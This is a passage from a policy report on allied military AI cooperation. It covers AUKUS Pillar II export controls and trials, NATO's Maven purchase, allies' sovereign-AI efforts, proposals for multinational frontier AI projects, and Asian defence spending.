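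Australia keeps a list of controlled military and dual-use technology, and this software is likely to be on it. Before September 2024, the Adelaide firm would have needed a permit from Defence Export Controls, part of the defence department, to send it abroad. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2024) notes that the controls cover software and designs as well as physical goods.

The American firm would have needed permission too. To make the software work, the firm has to tell the Australians how its drone moves and responds. If the drone is on the US Munitions List, sharing those details is an export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on military exports. DDTC, the State Department office that licenses these exports, would then have had to approve the firm's technical replies. The list includes uncrewed, untethered vessels rated above 3,000 pounds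 (about 1,360 kilograms) that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles, according to DDTC's *U.S. Munitions List Final Rule* (2025).

On 1 September 2024, the three governments exempted most of their defence trade with one another from these requirements. The two firms can now do the following:

1. The Adelaide firm enrols as an "Authorized User", which lets it receive American military data without a licence. This can take up to 120 days, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access types* (2024). The American firm registers with DDTC.
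2. Both firms check that nothing they plan to send is on their government's list of excluded technologies.
3. The Adelaide firm notifies the Australian government and sends the software.
4. The American firm sends back its drone data. The transfer must stay within the three countries and below a value limit, as the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets out.

American control continues after the transfer. If the Adelaide firm uses the American data to build a better navigation system, it needs American permission to sell that system to Japan. Greenwalt and Corben call this the ITAR "taint" in *AUKUS enablers* and argue that it discourages commercial companies from working with the Pentagon. The taint could be a particular problem for AI, because a commercial developer may not want to restrict its worldwide sales for one navy contract.

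### How the excluded list can still stop it

The American list of excluded technologies takes up several pages, and at least two of its entries could affect the Adelaide firm. Under one, design methods, engineering analysis and manufacturing know-how for undersea vessels still need a licence if they relate to parts used only in classified payloads, or only in classified techniques for making an undersea drone harder to detect. A payload is whatever a drone carries to do its job, and the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) gives navigation as an example. The other entry covers many items controlled under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among states to limit the spread of missiles. Motion sensors that can guide a drone for weeks may also be good enough to guide a missile.

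The firms could probably share ordinary navigation software without a licence. In August 2024, after companies objected to an earlier draft, the State Department removed a broader exclusion of manufacturing know-how for uncrewed vessels, according to the Federal Register (2024). If the software belonged to a secret payload, however, the firms might be free to exchange the finished program but still need a licence to explain how they designed it. An engineer who has to trust an AI system wants that explanation, including how the developers trained it and where it fails.

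An excluded item can still go through the normal licensing process. The State Department reviewed three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list ruled out the exemption for about 18% of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, according to the Federal Register (2025). That is quick for arms exports but slow for programmers who revise their code every day.

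The 18% figure probably understates the list's importance for new technology, because it counts requests for routine items alongside requests for the most advanced ones. It also leaves out projects that firms never proposed because they expected trouble. Greenwalt and Corben estimated in 2024 that the reforms would free 70–80% of the three countries' defence trade, but they described the result as "AUKUS by country, but not by technology".

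In December 2025, the State Department refused to loosen the undersea entry, saying it still needed to review these exports to protect critical technologies. Five months later, the three defence ministers promised to narrow the list. Washington had published no change by 1 June 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026). Australian officials were also lobbying Congress to ease restrictions on missile-related items.

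About 620 Australian organisations had registered to use the exemptions by mid-2026, and they had sent more than A$460 million of exports to Britain and the United States without permits, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*. The export figure includes sales that would have gone ahead with a permit, so it is a better measure of the paperwork saved than of the new cooperation created.

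Australia had to change its laws to get this access, because the US Congress made the exemption conditional on Australia and Britain having export controls comparable to American ones. According to the University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls*, giving listed technology to some foreigners inside Australia without a permit has been an offence since March 2025. This fits Morrow's theory that a weaker ally gives up some freedom of action in return for what the stronger one provides, although Australia's immediate return was technology, and its protection came from a much older treaty.

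### What the trials tested

The three countries have tested AI and autonomous systems together since 2023, at first mostly on land and in the air, and later mostly at sea.

| Trial | What the partners did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| England, April 2023 | Used a group of drones and ground vehicles to find and track military targets | The teams exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight |
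| South Australia, late 2023 (TORVICE) | Attacked robotic vehicles with jamming, lasers and interference with navigation signals | Data on the vehicles' weaknesses, mostly unpublished |
| United States, from 2024 (RAAIT) | Fed detections from AI-equipped drones into shared systems for choosing a response | Officials reported faster responses |
| Australia, July 2025 | Ran AI on an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft to process submarine-hunting data | First use of the algorithms on an Australian P-8 |
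| Britain and Australia, 2025 | Controlled Excalibur, a large British undersea drone, from a centre in Australia | The drone operated in British waters under remote control |
| Eastern Australia, late 2025 (Maritime Big Play) | Tested about 30 industry systems in realistic missions | Engineers worked on weaknesses during the exercise |
| Scotland, September 2026 | Launched an American Mk 48 torpedo, without a warhead, from Excalibur | Successful launch |

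The P-8 trial is the best evidence of shared military AI. The P-8 drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and the algorithm helped the crew process large amounts of data from all three countries' buoys. In August 2024, Greenwalt and Corben wrote that a common algorithm for maritime surveillance data was close to becoming the partners' first operational joint capability. It took about another year to reach an Australian aircraft.

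Public accounts of these trials give almost no performance figures. They omit how many submarines the algorithm missed, how often it raised a false alarm and whether a crew without it would have done worse. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy would want to know the miss rate. But outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the system is useful or the demonstration was just well rehearsed.

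The torpedo launch was a narrower test, of connections and control more than of AI. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, reports that the aim was to prove the connection between the weapon and the drone. British submarines normally carry a different torpedo, the Spearfish, so the launch tested whether one ally's vehicle could launch another's weapon.

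### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026, the three AUKUS defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project" in Singapore, to develop payloads and enabling systems for undersea drones. Enabling systems include the software and communications that let drones share information and work with crewed ships. Delivery is due to start in 2027. The drones are meant to protect seabed infrastructure, hunt submarines, clear mines, carry supplies and strike targets, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*.

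The partners will mostly build separately at first and move to joint development in a later phase. Each country will start by developing its own payloads, concentrating on a different kind of effect, and the other two will be able to buy them and fit them to their own drones. This order makes the 2027 deadline easier to meet because each government can use equipment and suppliers it already has. The first deliveries will therefore be a better test of whether the allies can agree on common connections than of whether they can design a system together.

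Britain is leading work on three payloads, which Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) describes:

- a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many points along the drone's path into a sharp image of the seabed
- a submarine-detecting sensor that the drone can leave behind
- a device for disrupting a target without physically destroying it.

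Australia has revealed payloads such as supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones for three of its own uncrewed vessels, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026).

Britain has promised £150 million for the project, about 0.05% of the £298 billion it plans to spend on defence over four years. Australia plans to invest up to A$5.8 billion in uncrewed undersea warfare over a decade, but most of this seems to be for national programmes that would exist without AUKUS.

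Squire Patton Boggs points out that the excluded list covers the kind of technology the partners' flagship project is supposed to develop, because the project's most valuable payloads are likely to be classified. Unless the US government narrows the list, the project's engineers may need more licences than a company selling ordinary spare parts.

### Is Pillar II too slow?

Four years and eight months passed between the announcement of AUKUS and its first signature project. In January 2026, *Impact and effort*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, reported a growing view among experts that Pillar II was a "solution in search of a problem", with too many areas of work to produce the quick results its founders wanted. The centre thought Pillar II was making progress but recommended concentrating on a few military needs, such as large numbers of cheap drones. John Healey, then the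 British defence secretary and one of the ministers in charge, agreed with some of the criticism, saying in Singapore that "we talked too much and delivered too little".

David Nockels, the official who runs Australia's part of Pillar II, told companies in mid-2026 that the claim it has delivered nothing "could not be further from the truth" and that much of the work is classified. His unclassified examples included the P-8 algorithm, tests of quantum clocks and joint flights of hypersonic vehicles. He said companies see so few Pillar II contracts because the Australian government pays for the work mainly through its normal defence programmes. It does this so that each project has a military customer who wants the finished product.

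That is a sensible way to avoid prototypes that nobody buys, but it makes Pillar II harder to judge, because a successful contract may not be labelled as part of it. The secrecy argument is also impossible to check. Nearly all of Nockels's public examples are tests, and a successful test can come years before regular use. The critics therefore seem right about delivery up to 2026, but it is wrong to claim that Pillar II has made no progress.

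### Data, networks and time to decide

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg predicted many of these difficulties in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that AI would make it harder for allies to operate together, because they would adopt it at different speeds, store data in incompatible formats and hesitate to share the sensitive data that AI systems need. It would also make joint decisions harder by speeding up warfare, which would leave allied governments less time to consult one another. Enemies could use AI to spread false information and divide the allies. He thought that allies could reduce these problems through common standards and data-sharing agreements.

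AUKUS supports his worry about data less than one might expect. The three countries pooled sonobuoy data for the P-8 trial, and in 2023 they exchanged trained models. Sharing a model can be easier than sharing its training data, although the model may reveal some of that data. But these partners have shared secrets since the 1940s, and all three fly the P-8. Allies with different aircraft and less trust would find the same trial much harder.

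Incompatible systems remain a serious problem. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a plan to merge 17 military networks used to communicate with allies into a single network. Companies working on Pillar II must also meet different national cybersecurity standards, which Nockels called one of the most pressing barriers. A small firm may have to prove twice that its computers are secure before it can work on a joint project. The signature project's common control systems and shared standards are the kind of solution Lin-Greenberg recommended, but they need to work outside planned exercises.

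His warning about decisions is harder to check, because exercises rarely include a real political disagreement. American defence officials expect commanders in future wars to make some decisions in seconds instead of minutes, according to the United States Studies Centre. An AI system can combine allied reports that quickly, but a minister can't approve her country's part in an attack in the same time.

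### Different rules on targets

Allies that share battlefield information may still disagree about what they can lawfully attack. Britain and Australia are parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which bars attacks on objects that do not contribute effectively to military action. The United States has not ratified the protocol and takes a broader view, under which some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities, may be lawful targets.

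Suppose American analysts label images to train a target-recognition model and mark some oil facilities as military targets. A British unit that uses the model may receive suggestions that British lawyers would reject. The software could attach each country's rules to its suggestions, but the developers would first have to separate identifying an object from deciding whether it may be attacked.

In past coalitions, allies handled such differences with a "red card", which let a national officer keep that country's forces out of a strike. This works when planners have hours to choose targets, but less well for an underwater drone that has to act on its own because radio signals cannot reach it. The governments would have to agree on limits before launch, for example by allowing the drone to track any submarine but attack only in a defined area.

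Undersea surveillance may be a good place to start because it raises fewer of these problems than air strikes on cities. The allies can share sonar that identifies objects even if they don't agree on when to attack them. But legal differences will matter more once drones carry sea mines and torpedoes.

### Buying AI together in NATO

NATO has avoided many of these development problems by buying a finished product. In March 2025, its communications agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium that runs NATO's military operations. The software combines reports, images and other data on a shared map and uses AI to help staff identify targets and plan operations. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after setting out the requirement.

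That is much faster than Pillar II, but Palantir had already spent years developing Maven with the US military, so NATO was paying for the last stage of a long American project. Allied engineers also learn less from buying a system than from building one. A Norwegian or Polish company gains little experience from installing Palantir's software, whereas the British firms working on AUKUS sonar will know how to make the next version.

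A common purchase gives staff from 32 countries the same software in one headquarters, but it doesn't make their national systems compatible or oblige any member to share its best intelligence. France, for instance, has developed its own military data platform, Artemis.IA, with French companies. NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off, but each government still interprets its own legal duties.

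Common buying helps with burden sharing, the division of defence costs among allies. NATO normally pays for headquarters systems from a common fund, which members pay into under a formula based on national income. Under AUKUS, each government pays mainly for its own projects and hopes the others will buy the results. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory suggests that the AUKUS method works for equipment each navy wants anyway, such as sonar, but will produce too little of what benefits everyone, such as shared standards and test data.

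NATO's choice also makes its headquarters dependent on one American supplier. Britain and Australia would keep more control over software they built themselves, but only over the parts that contain no American technology. Under ITAR, the Australian maker of a jointly built navigation system could need the US government's permission to sell it to anyone else.

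## What do allies do when they doubt American protection?

Allies accept American control over shared technology partly because American forces help defend them. Since 2025, the Trump administration has told them to expect less of that help, and in January 2026 it threatened several NATO members with tariffs in a dispute over Danish territory. Most allies have responded by hedging, which means keeping the alliance while building alternatives in case it fails.

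### What Washington has changed

The defence treaties have not changed, but the administration now describes its role in them differently. In its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the White House promised to stop "propping up the entire world order like Atlas", a line Lawfare quotes from a passage on burden sharing. It also questioned whether European allies would remain reliable in the long term, according to WBHM's *Trump's security strategy slams European allies and asserts U.S. power*.

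The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy followed in January 2026. It offered allies outside the Indo-Pacific "critical but more limited support", the German broadcaster DW reported. The Pentagon also judged South Korea capable of taking primary responsibility for deterring North Korea, according to Fortune (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *The US National Defense Strategy* explains that the Pentagon promised to favour "model allies", those that spend enough on defence and do more against threats in their own regions.

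These documents do not bind the president. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) describes such a strategy as a public message and a set of instructions to officials, and few administrations have followed theirs closely. Troop numbers are better evidence of policy, and they have changed much less than the language in these documents.

In September 2026, the Pentagon was considering withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of the about 80,000 American troops in Europe, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). By mid-November, allies expected a cut of about 5,000, mostly from Germany. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) says the expected cut was smaller because Washington was pleased that NATO members were spending more and because it needed European bases for its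 war with Iran.

In 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from cutting its troops in Europe below 76,000 without consulting allies and analysing the risks. Even the smaller cut could take the total slightly below that. But Großwald points out that the limit applied to funds for a budget year that ended on 30 September, and that President Trump makes the final decision on troops.

The Greenland dispute was a different kind of shock because one ally wanted part of another's territory, a case that Snyder's theory of abandonment and entrapment barely covers. In January 2026, Trump demanded control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, and threatened tariffs on eight European NATO members that had sided with Denmark. He withdrew the threat within days, and the dispute later ended in a security pact that left Greenland's sovereignty unchanged, according to YAC News' *Pentagon weighs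 withdrawing up to 40,000 US troops from Europe* (2026).

### What allies believe

Public confidence in the United States was low even before the Greenland dispute. In an Asahi Shimbun poll in early 2025, 77% of Japanese respondents doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a military crisis, and 15% believed it would. In a Pew Research Center survey that spring, 59% of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and 55% named it as their most important ally. In a November 2025 poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations, about 16% of respondents in the EU countries surveyed saw the United States as an ally.

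These polls used different questions, so the percentages are not comparable. They also measured public opinion, and ministers see intelligence and military plans that voters do not. But the polls suggest that confidence can fall a long way while nearly all the troops stay in place.

Some officials find reassurance in American self-interest. Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, said in October 2026 that the United States keeps forces in Europe "because it benefits the US". If he is right, allies can expect protection wherever the United States needs their bases, but they have less reason to expect the United States to share technology it could keep for itself.

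### Paying more to stay close

The simplest response is to become a model ally. NATO members pledged in 2025 to raise military spending to 3.5% of national income and spend another 1.5% on related security. Countries bordering Russia have offered to help pay for hosting American troops. The smaller troop cut suggests that paying more works, although the Iran war makes it hard to tell how much the money mattered.

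Higher defence spending has not secured allies reliable access to AI. The June 2026 US order against foreign use of Anthropic's models made no exception for allies that met their spending targets. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again at its discretion. Allies can offer bases and soldiers in return for protection, but the US government needs neither to train an AI model.

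The United Arab Emirates has offered something closer to what American AI companies need. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a giant American data-centre project. Chatham House considers this an example of aligning with Washington from a position of strength, but few allies have as much money and spare energy as the UAE. Even the UAE's assistant foreign minister for technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should help design controls on AI rather than have them "imposed".

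An extreme version of this strategy is the "Vassal's Wager", a term eva b explains on the online forum LessWrong. A middle power (a state with significant resources that is neither the United States nor China) allies itself with a superpower racing to build superhuman AI and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty. But a superpower with a decisive lead would need fewer partners, so the ally's bargaining power may be lowest just when it needs that respect.

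### How much American AI could allies replace?

Sovereign AI means models and infrastructure that a state can keep running without another state's permission. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU all want more of it, but their public projects are small compared with the American industry.

| | Public money | Public computing power | Leading local developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, announced in 2025 | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips | Google DeepMind, based in London but American-owned |
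| **Canada** | C$2 billion (£1.1 billion) for computing power | New public supercomputers planned | Cohere, which makes models for businesses |
| **Japan** | About ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic AI, according to press reports in late 2025 | ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia chips | Sakana AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks |
| **EU** | More than €20 billion, mainly for AI data centres | Jupiter, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, plus five planned "gigafactories" | Mistral |

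The three supercomputers in the table have about 35,600 chips between them, each roughly as fast as an H100. That is less than a fifth of the average for the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres in mid-2026. Private companies add more computing power in all four places, but some of the largest of these companies are American.

The EU's gigafactories would make the biggest difference. Each should have at least 100,000 specialised AI chips by 2027, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Five gigafactories would have the computing power of 500,000 H100s if each chip matched an H100, or about 1.15 million if each matched Google's TPUv7. In mid-2026, the world's largest AI data centres already amounted to about 12 million H100 equivalents, including those under construction. The EU might therefore reach 4–10% of that total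 a year later, but the total will have grown by then.

Costs at the frontier are also rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues extrapolate from past trends to estimate what the most expensive training run and computing cluster will cost each year, though they warn that the method has serious limitations.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading training run** | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
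| **Leading computing cluster** | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Canada's £1.1 billion would have bought about half of the leading cluster in 2025, but would buy only about 7% of the one projected for 2028. The EU's €20 billion could pay for roughly one such cluster, and a leading company may build several. A government could spend less by using better methods, as the French company Mistral did to produce models somewhat below the frontier.

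For many everyday uses, a model slightly behind the best is good enough, and an open-weight model could not be cut off from abroad. But open-weight models, many of them Chinese, may not replace the American models that matter most for security. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the best Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

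Hardware is harder to replace than models. All three supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories will probably need them too. Washington could not easily disable chips already installed, but it could refuse export licences for replacements, which a data centre needs every few years. These projects would therefore protect allies from a sudden cut-off better than from a long one.

Governments have made more progress in replacing ordinary software. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June 2026 that it would drop the American company Palantir in favour of a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also chosen a European supplier. Both countries belong to NATO, which had bought Palantir's software for its headquarters a year earlier. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to keep using both, with European systems for national security data and American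 ones for most businesses.

Britain is aiming for leverage more than self-sufficiency. When a member of the House of Lords asked about dependence on American companies, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that Britain would develop "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Building such a chokepoint would cost less than copying the whole American industry, but the Dutch experience with ASML shows that owning one can attract American pressure.

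Farrell and Newman would expect the June order to push allies towards alternatives, and it strengthened the case for sovereign AI in London and Brussels. But Canada and the EU had announced most of the projects above before 2026, so economic ambition and older worries about dependence must explain much of the spending.

### Working with other middle powers

Japan has set up AI dialogues with countries including India, Malaysia and France to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese companies and help its own firms sell abroad, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). Japanese and French officials held their first high-level AI talks in June, with SoftBank and Sakana AI present. In July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and her Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi, agreed to cooperate more on data centres and semiconductors.

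India has a huge market and many engineers, and Malaysia hosts large data centres. But neither can supply Japan with a frontier model, and both import most of their advanced chips. The dialogues may lead to joint projects, but for now they bring Japanese firms more customers and don't provide Japan with a substitute for American AI.

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries gain more from using AI widely than from owning the most powerful model. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that would stay out of frontier development. The two governments would jointly fund ready-to-use military AI, buy systems together under common standards, and share the work of safety testing. They would also run joint wargames and exchange specialists. Other allies in Europe and Asia could join later.

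This plan suits the two countries' budgets, and common standards would give small firms a bigger market. It does less to reduce dependence on American models, and if British and Canadian hospitals adopt AI faster by using those models, another cut-off would do more damage. The partnership would improve security only if the two governments also insisted on systems that could switch between models, or kept a weaker model in reserve.

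### Designs for building frontier AI together

Abecassis and colleagues think that middle powers could reach the frontier if they pooled their computing power, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so each new member lowers the others' share. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available talent, because it includes people who have built careers at American companies and may not want to leave.

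Several proposals describe how such a project might work. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead starts from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people and institutions worldwide to buy shares in them.

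| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays?** | The EU, member governments and private partners | Member governments and outside investors, in return for shares | Shareholders |
| **Who controls the model?** | A board of member governments | Member governments, with 52% of shares for the United States | The company, under its government's rules |
| **What happens when a member leaves?** | Members would make long funding commitments, and the others could expel one for serious misconduct | The draft treaty has no exit clause | An investor sells its shares |

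The European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Britain, Canada and Switzerland could join EU countries as founders. Each member would appoint one political representative to the board. Votes would be partly weighted by investment, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would approve important releases, and a director would run the laboratory day to day.

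Long funding commitments matter because AI chips wear out or become outdated in about four years. Petropoulos and colleagues point to the original CERN, where members commit to at least seven years of funding before they can withdraw. A similar rule would protect the AI laboratory's budget, but engineers would still keep what they had learned, and a data centre in a departing country would stay there. The founders would need to agree in advance who would keep the trained models and the chips if a member left.

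The EU has started a smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the CERN design, believes RAISE could become the research hub of that design if governments plan it well. Without €25 billion of data centres, though, the hub would not replace American frontier models.

The United States belonged to Intelsat from the start. In 1964, the members agreed to invest capital and pay for the satellite service they used. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Australia,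 Canada and Japan. Europe could therefore delay such decisions but not block them indefinitely.

The United States accepted these limits because it wanted to win friends in the Cold War and move quickly. Its allies accepted American dominance because Europe could not yet build a rival system, and they secured a promise to renegotiate. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. Intelsat had global coverage by 1969, so the arrangement did not stop the technology from working.

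The AGI version would have nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States or any four other founders could block them.

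Forethought suggests two technical protections against a founder that tries to seize the project. Engineers would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece, so that at least six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. The others could still use the model if up to three founders left. Each founder's leadership would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

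But half of those data centres would be in the United States, and a government determined to take them over might disable the switches first. A member that left and trained its own frontier model without permission would lose access to AI-related trade, but this penalty would be hard to impose on the United States. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The lack of an exit clause is a serious gap, because the United States is the member whose departure would matter most.

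Open global investment is easy for allies to leave, but it protects them the least. A British pension fund with shares in an American AI company would receive part of the company's profits, but British customers would still lose access to its AI if Washington restricted exports. Of the three designs, only the CERN design would give allies their own supply of AI, and it would cost them the most.

### Together or separately?

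American unreliability is a problem that allies share, so it could lead them to work together. Intelsat offers some support for this, because European governments negotiated as a bloc and won more influence than each could probably have won alone. But unreliability also makes American favour scarcer and more valuable, which encourages each ally to seek its own deal.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second tendency is so strong. Suppose four governments could build a shared laboratory if each paid 5. If all four pay, each gets a model worth 8, a net gain of 3. If any government drops out, the project fails and the others lose the 5 they paid. Each could instead make a separate deal with Washington worth 2.

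If a government thinks each of the other three is 90% likely to pay, independently of the rest, the chance that all three will pay is 73%. Its expected gain from joining the laboratory is then 0.73 × 8 − 5, or about 0.8, so it prefers the separate deal, which is worth 2. It would choose the laboratory only if it were at least about 96% sure of each partner. If Washington broke half its promises, the separate deal would be worth only 1 on average, but the government would still need to be about 91% sure of each partner.

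Doubts about Washington therefore help the joint project less than trust among its members would. The founders could reduce the need for that trust by agreeing that nobody pays until everyone has signed. A failed attempt would then cost little, and each government could still go to Washington afterwards. A member might still sign and later leave for a better American offer, but long commitments like CERN's would address that danger.

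So far, allies have mostly acted separately. Britain asked Washington for its own exemption in June 2026, and the EU negotiated with Anthropic to get access for its cybersecurity agency. Chatham House finds that middle powers are not forming alliances to pool their resources and bargain with the United States and China. Japan's dialogues and the British–Canadian proposal have no shared budget comparable to the cost of a frontier model.

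The EU's joint data centres are the main exception. EU members already have a common budget, a court and decades of practice at sharing costs, so they need less trust to start a new project. This fits the theory that institutions make cooperation easier, and it suggests that Britain, Canada and Japan could join a European project more quickly than they could start their own.

Most governments think they can work with the United States on AI while also building their own capacity. In June 2026, the EU joined Pax Silica while continuing to fund its own AI infrastructure. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations for the Canadian company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from that approach, but he describes what allies are doing accurately.

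## Does rising defence spending in Asia help or hinder cooperation?

Asian governments are spending more on their own forces, partly because they fear China or North Korea and partly because they doubt the United States would protect them. Military spending in Asia and Oceania rose 8.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest increase since 2009, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026).

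Higher defence spending could help allies cooperate on AI by paying for shared systems, making each ally a more useful partner, and easing American complaints about burden sharing. But it could hinder cooperation if governments favour national suppliers, buy systems that cannot exchange data, or start to believe they can act alone.

### What six governments spend

| | Spending in 2025 | Share of GDP | Change since 2024 | Change since 2016 |
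|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** (estimate) | $336 billion | 1.7% | +7.4% | +62% |
| **India** | $92.1 billion | 2.3% | +8.9% | +39% |
| **Japan** | $62.2 billion | 1.4% | +9.7% | +61% |
| **South Korea** | $47.8 billion | 2.6% | +2.6% | +30% |
| **Australia** | $35.3 billion | 1.9% | +3.0% | +18% |
| **Taiwan** | $18.2 billion | 2.1% | +14% | +59% |

These are SIPRI's figures, with the changes adjusted for inflation. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan together spent about $164 billion, less than half as much as China. China's increase in 2025, about $23 billion, was more than Taiwan's military budget. The four therefore have good reason to share development costs.

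South Korea's parliament has since set the 2027 defence budget at 72.6 trillion won ($54.7 billion), up 7.3%, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). Japan's budget for the year from April 2026 is ¥8.8 trillion, or ¥9.0 trillion including spending to ease the effects of American bases on local communities. Japan's Defence Ministry has asked for about ¥8.9 trillion for the following year. The final figure should be much higher, because about 160 items in the request have no price yet, according to Naval News' *Japan's Record FY2027 Budget Request* (2026). A senior official expected it to reach around ¥10 trillion, according to *What is Japan seeking with another record defense budget request?* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

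Defence spending totals depend heavily on what a government counts. By SIPRI's definition, Japan spent 1.4% of GDP in 2025, its highest share since 1958, but the Japanese government says it reached 2%. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2026), the higher figure is based on spending of about ¥11 trillion, which includes extra money approved during the year and "complementary initiatives", such as research and public infrastructure. The government also divides that total by Japan's 2022 GDP, which was smaller in yen than its 2025 GDP.

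Taiwan's government put its proposed 2026 defence spending at 3.3% of GDP after adding coast guard and veterans' costs, whereas SIPRI excludes veterans' benefits. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion. SIPRI's estimate is about a third higher because it counts items such as paramilitary forces, which a government may fund outside its defence budget.

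### What Washington asks for

The United States usually states its demands as a share of GDP, so these definitions matter. President Trump said Taiwan should spend 10%, and Taiwan's government pledged in 2025 to work towards 5% by 2030. Based on Taiwan's 2025 GDP, 5% would be about $43 billion and 10% would be about $87 billion, nearly five times what it spent that year.

In June 2025, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth asked Australia to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP as soon as possible. Australia had been planning for about 2.4% by 2033–34. In a joint fact sheet with the United States that November, South Korea said it planned to reach 3.5% and would buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. In June 2026, Japan's ruling party cited countries that spend more than 3% when it proposed further increases.

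An ally can meet a target for defence spending as a share of GDP even if its new equipment doesn't work with anyone else's. Such a target may also encourage governments to relabel civilian projects as defence. SIPRI has warned of this in NATO, where Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. The line between civilian and defence spending can be unclear in Asia too. South Korea's parliament added 192.6 billion won to the 2027 defence budget, in part to speed up the move of a military airport and make room for a semiconductor cluster.

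Higher spending does not guarantee American commitment either. South Korea spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than Japan or Australia, but in August 2026 Trump ordered smaller joint exercises with it. Arthur (2026) reports in *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* that Trump called the planned exercises "totally inappropriate and hostile", given his good relations with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. More money may settle a dispute about burden sharing, but this one was about how to treat North Korea.

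### How much of the money is for AI?

Japan's Defence Ministry planned ¥277 billion of new contracts for uncrewed systems in its 2026 budget, two and a half times as much as the year before. That is 3.4% of all new contracts in its build-up programme. About ¥100 billion of the money is for SHIELD, a planned coastal defence network of aerial, surface and underwater drones.

The projects that the ministry describes as AI are much smaller. They include ¥2.5 billion for the army's AI computing system, ¥4.5 billion for software that collects and checks information from social media, and ¥4.8 billion to design an autonomous drone that will fly alongside Japan's next fighter. The ministry's data cloud costs ¥67.6 billion. Research and development comes to about ¥710 billion, but most of this pays for missiles, aircraft and other equipment. Some projects appear in more than one category, so adding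 these numbers would count some money twice.

The 2027 request gives AI a higher priority but includes less detail about its cost. The ministry has not yet priced its three main AI and data projects: a system to help commanders make decisions, a platform for managing several AI models, and a more secure version of the cloud.

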